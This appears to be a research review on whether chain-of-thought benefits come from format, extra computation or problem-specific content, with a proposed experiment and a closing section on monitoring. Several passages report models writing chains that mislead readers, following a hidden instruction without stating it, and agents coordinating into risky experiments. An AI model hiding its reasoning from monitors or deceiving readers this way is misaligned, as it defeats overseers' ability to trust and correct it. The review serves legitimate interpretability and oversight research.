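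The amounts differ greatly, probably because the two models had different things to learn. Li and colleagues' model had already been trained to follow instructions and solve problems step by step, so its gain had to come from longer, more careful reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no such training and scored far below its ability. Such a model can learn from ten examples how to set out a solution, even if some steps are in the wrong place. The examples did little for models without the underlying skill, such as Mistral-7B, or for larger ones such as Qwen2.5-32B. Ten examples may also be too few to teach a model the bad habits it would learn from thousands of shuffled traces.

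The averages also hide large differences between tests. On College Math, a set of university-level problems, training on the mismatched examples gave 45.1% accuracy, nearly as much as the correct ones (47.9%), while the shuffled examples gave 21.8%, about the same as no training (21.6%). On MATH-500, the mismatched examples did worse than no training. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same untrained model scores 37.5% on College Math instead of 21.6%. Using the baseline scores from that comparison would reduce the mismatched examples' share of the gain from 34% to 27%.

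## Does a residual gain show that the format is doing the work?

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly without a chain, 46% with a mismatched chain and 80% with the original chain. It is natural to explain the six-point residual gain like this:

1. The mismatched chain contains no problem-specific content.
2. Accuracy with it is higher than the no-reasoning baseline.
3. So something other than problem-specific content raised accuracy.
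4. The only other thing the chain provides is the format of reasoning.
5. So the format raised accuracy.

The conclusion that content also matters little in ordinary chains depends on steps 1, 2 and 4. Only step 2 is a measurement, and either step 1 or step 4 can be false.

### Does the control remove the content?

For many controls, step 1 is false. A chain with its steps shuffled still contains "24 − 9 = 15". When Li and colleagues corrupted 70% of the digits in their training traces, the right digit was still the most likely one at each position. A residual gain under either control could therefore come entirely from content. A mismatched chain removes much more of the content, but it can still supply a useful method if it comes from a problem with the same structure.

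Researchers usually judge whether a chain contains anything useful by reading it as English, but a model may use the tokens differently. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is what the tokens mean to a human reader. It argues that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that their English meaning is a poor guide to how they do this. If so, a chain that looks irrelevant could still hold information the model uses.

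In an example from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing chains that would mislead a base model. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong answer. The trained model treated that word as a cue to return to its first answer, while the argument that followed misled the base model. A researcher who judged the chain by its conclusion would have classified it as wrong.

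Hidden information of this kind is a bigger concern when a model writes the chain than when it only reads one. The library chain can't encode anything about the bakery, because the model that wrote it never saw the bakery problem. But Valmeekam and colleagues' models wrote their irrelevant search records after seeing the maze, so those records could contain information about it that the checker doesn't detect. Researchers could test this by giving a model a maze along with a record it wrote for a different maze, then asking for the path through the new one. If accuracy fell sharply, the original records probably contained something specific to their mazes.

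### Could something other than format cause the gain?

Any text after the question gives the model extra forward passes, and *Reading Between the Dots* shows how a model can use them. When DeepSeek V3 answered without filler, the position that produced the answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler dots, this fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the dots, which in turn drew on the question. A mismatched chain provides as many positions, so a model could use them in the same way while ignoring the words.

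Wang and Reid found little benefit from length alone once a model is writing a full chain. They sampled many solutions to each problem from 25 models and paired shorter and longer solutions that followed the same plan, with the longer one at least 1.5 times as long. On MATH-500, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Where length did help, the extra text tended to contain checks of the work. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference. But every solution was a full chain, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first few hundred tokens add over no chain.

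They also rewrote chains in concise and wordy versions with the same calculations. The wordy versions usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. When they hid every number, the benefit roughly tripled on four arithmetic tests, and filler of the same length produced no benefit. The benefit may come from content as well as style, because a wordier explanation can make it clearer which quantities to combine.

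A model can also come to depend on a fixed layout. In another experiment from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3-235B answered two questions in one output. The researchers rewarded it for getting the second answer right and penalised it if its first chain discussed the second question. After training, it answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting the first chain lowered accuracy to 94.4%, and replacing the chain with a single random token fully restored it. One token adds very little computation and has no reasoning style, so the model apparently only needed something in that position. This is an effect of format in a loose sense, since it doesn't depend on text that looks like careful reasoning.

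A model trained on foreign traces may also learn something useful from them and keep the benefit regardless of what it writes later. The maze experiments don't rule this out.

### If empty text helps, is content unnecessary?

Even if format explained the whole residual gain in the opening example, it would account for only 6 of the 40 points that the original chain adds. If the mismatched chain had also scored 80%, the two chains could still have worked in different ways, and the model could still have relied on the original chain's content when given that chain.

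The hidden states of DeepSeek V3 suggest that the model uses dots and written steps differently. *Reading Between the Dots* compared the two on linked equations. With dots, the intermediate values were spread across the filler and appeared from earlier to later layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is only a visual comparison on one task, and a model that is about to write a number has to represent it somewhere. Still, it is a reason not to assume that filler and reasoning help by the same process.

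### Does an invalid chain mean that no reasoning took place?

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* explicitly rejects the inference that a residual gain is produced by the format. A model can compute things it doesn't write down, as DeepSeek V3 did with rows of dots. The maze models may have worked out the right path internally while writing a search through another maze. Researchers could test this by looking for the first moves of the right path in the hidden states at the trace's tokens.

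Kambhampati and colleagues make a related argument about the word "aha", which DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes in its chains. A person who says "aha" may have just understood something. In their view, a model has no such internal state to change, because its next forward pass differs only in having one more token in the context. This leaves out the hidden states that the model computes at that token and can use when it computes later ones. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that "aha" marks an insight, though the hidden states don't show that it does.

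### Does a residual gain of zero rule out priming?

Harm from the wrong content can hide a benefit from the format, but a real priming effect might also fail to show up for other reasons.

If careful-looking text primes a model to imitate a careful author, as Lanham and colleagues suggested, most of the benefit should come through what the model writes next. A forced one-letter answer leaves almost no room for that. Instructions, worked examples or training may also have already primed the model in the baseline condition, so that more text in the same style adds nothing.

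Unfamiliar text could hide the effect too. Wang and Reid tested 335 of their wordy rewrites with speculative decoding, in which a model accepts or rejects a draft's tokens. The model rejected the first token every time, even when it had written the draft itself from a different prompt. A chain about another problem is presumably even less like what the model would have written.

### What would prove each position wrong?

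Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens raise accuracy but argue against calling them thoughts. Besides the maze results, they cite question-answering experiments in which models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. They also cite studies in which traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but human readers rated them the least interpretable.

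Their main claim is that intermediate tokens don't have to have a readable meaning. One clear example establishes this, so critics would have to show that readable meaning produced the benefit in every supposed example. Their other suggestion, that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning, is easier to test. On the longer arithmetic problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which Kambhampati co-authored, regular traces from other problems failed where correct traces succeeded, so the suggestion doesn't hold in general.

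They also speculate that a trace works as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, some added text *PA* makes a solution more likely:

P(solution given *T* + *PA*) > P(solution given *T*)

This may be a useful way to think about training, but it can't show whether the format produces the gain, because a correct calculation and meaningless text that helps both satisfy the inequality.

Ballon and colleagues conclude that most of a chain's value comes from its meaning for the particular question. This would be wrong if foreign chains of the same length gave most of the original chains' benefit, but they did not come close to doing so in any of the results. Format would also matter more than the results suggest if foreign chains still helped a lot after researchers removed everything that favoured a particular answer. Ballon and colleagues did not test whether chains faithfully describe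 a model's internal computation.

Wang and Wei credit the words of a chain and their close neighbours. This is compatible with Ballon and colleagues' view, because the words and phrases in a chain are mostly specific to its problem. The two accounts differ in how much of the argument a reader needs to follow. To test this, researchers could arrange the same three-word blocks in two orders that support different answers. If the model's answer changed with the order, short phrases alone could not explain it. Liu's object-swapping task, where the order of the records matters, suggests a limit to Wang and Wei's account, at least for small models.

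*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* argues that a trace's usefulness and its validity are separate properties. On its benchmark, partly scrambled traces were useful but never valid. It is unclear how often the two separate in large models, and the paper warns against extrapolating directly from its small ones. It also doesn't claim that content is unimportant, because models trained on correct traces did far better on long problems.

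### An experiment that separates format, computation and content

A better experiment would vary the style and content of a chain independently while holding its length fixed. For the bakery problem, the reasoning style would be the usual worked solution, and the plain style would list the same facts, such as "trays 4, rolls per tray 6, total 24, sold 9, left 15". Chains with foreign content would use the library problem instead, again in both styles. Chains with no content would use stock phrases such as "Let me break this down step by step" for the reasoning style and dots for the plain style.

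The table shows invented accuracies in percent for a model that scores 40% without a chain.

| Style | Content from this problem | Content from another problem | No content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| Plain | 77 | 33 | 42 |

Reasoning style beats plain style by 2 or 3 points in every column, so a negative residual gain doesn't show that format is useless. An ordinary mismatched chain, which is the reasoning-style text about another problem, scores 36%, a residual gain of −4 points. Compared with the stock phrases, correct content adds 36 points and foreign content takes away 8. Dots beat no chain by 2 points, which is the best estimate here of the benefit from extra computation.

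Ballon and colleagues tested two of these six conditions, the original and mismatched chains, and also measured the baseline. They did not test the plain versions, so their experiment can't separate a small benefit of style from the harm of foreign content.

Garcia's experiment, which crossed right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines, is a good model for the analysis because Garcia set out what each explanation predicted. In the larger design, format priming predicts that reasoning style will do better in every column. If content matters, the first column should do best in both rows. If computation explains most of the gain, dots should do nearly as well as the original chain.

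The hardest part is changing the style without changing the content. Wang and Reid checked whether chains were equivalent with a program that turns each chain into a graph of its calculations and the links between them, and also with a language model. The benefit of wordy chains looked three to four times as large with the program as with the language model. The plain version will usually be shorter, so researchers would also need to pad it with dots to equalise the lengths.

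Style and content may also interact. Fluent reasoning could make a model rely more on foreign content, and the added harm would hide a benefit of style in the middle column. The column without content avoids this problem.

If two styles gave different outcomes on 10% of the questions, it would take about 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is too small, but MMLU-Pro is large enough. Running the experiment with both forced answers and free continuation would also make sense, since priming may mainly affect what the model writes next.

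### What does this mean for monitoring?

People increasingly read chains of thought to find out what AI systems are doing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* mentions an investigation in which the evaluation group METR read the reasoning of a large group of interacting agents and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments. Such work depends on the chains showing, at least roughly, why the agents acted as they did.

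This kind of monitoring may still be useful when there is a residual gain, and it may be unreliable even when the chain's content helps a lot. A model that answers better after reading a relevant chain is using the text, but the model that wrote the chain may have left out an important reason for its answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against relying on chains of thought for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is better evidence that the chains correspond to internal computation. They would rather have independent verifiers check the solutions themselves. They also cite an experiment in which people judged answers they couldn't check. Those who also saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

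*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* takes a milder view, accepting that monitoring can be useful even when chains are imperfect. It warns that chains that are reliable on familiar problems may become less reliable on harder ones. Many of the invalid traces on its hardest problems had no syntax or arithmetic errors, so a monitor could detect the mistakes only by comparing the trace with the problem. The paper also cites evidence that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without a chain, but notes that a necessary chain can still be wrong.

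A model can also pursue a hidden instruction without writing anything about it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" to a multiplication problem whenever the answer was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and in 44.5% when it first counted from 1 to 100 as filler, with no loss of accuracy on the other problems. Filler did not significantly improve compliance with two more complicated rules. The researchers present this as evidence of a capability, not as a realistic case of a model evading a monitor.

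*Reading Between the Dots* suggests monitoring hidden states as well as text, since its method recovered most of the unwritten values. But the method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models. It worked on tasks where the hidden steps were numbers or names and the model had no reason to conceal them. An intention to deceive would be harder to find because it may not correspond to any single word.
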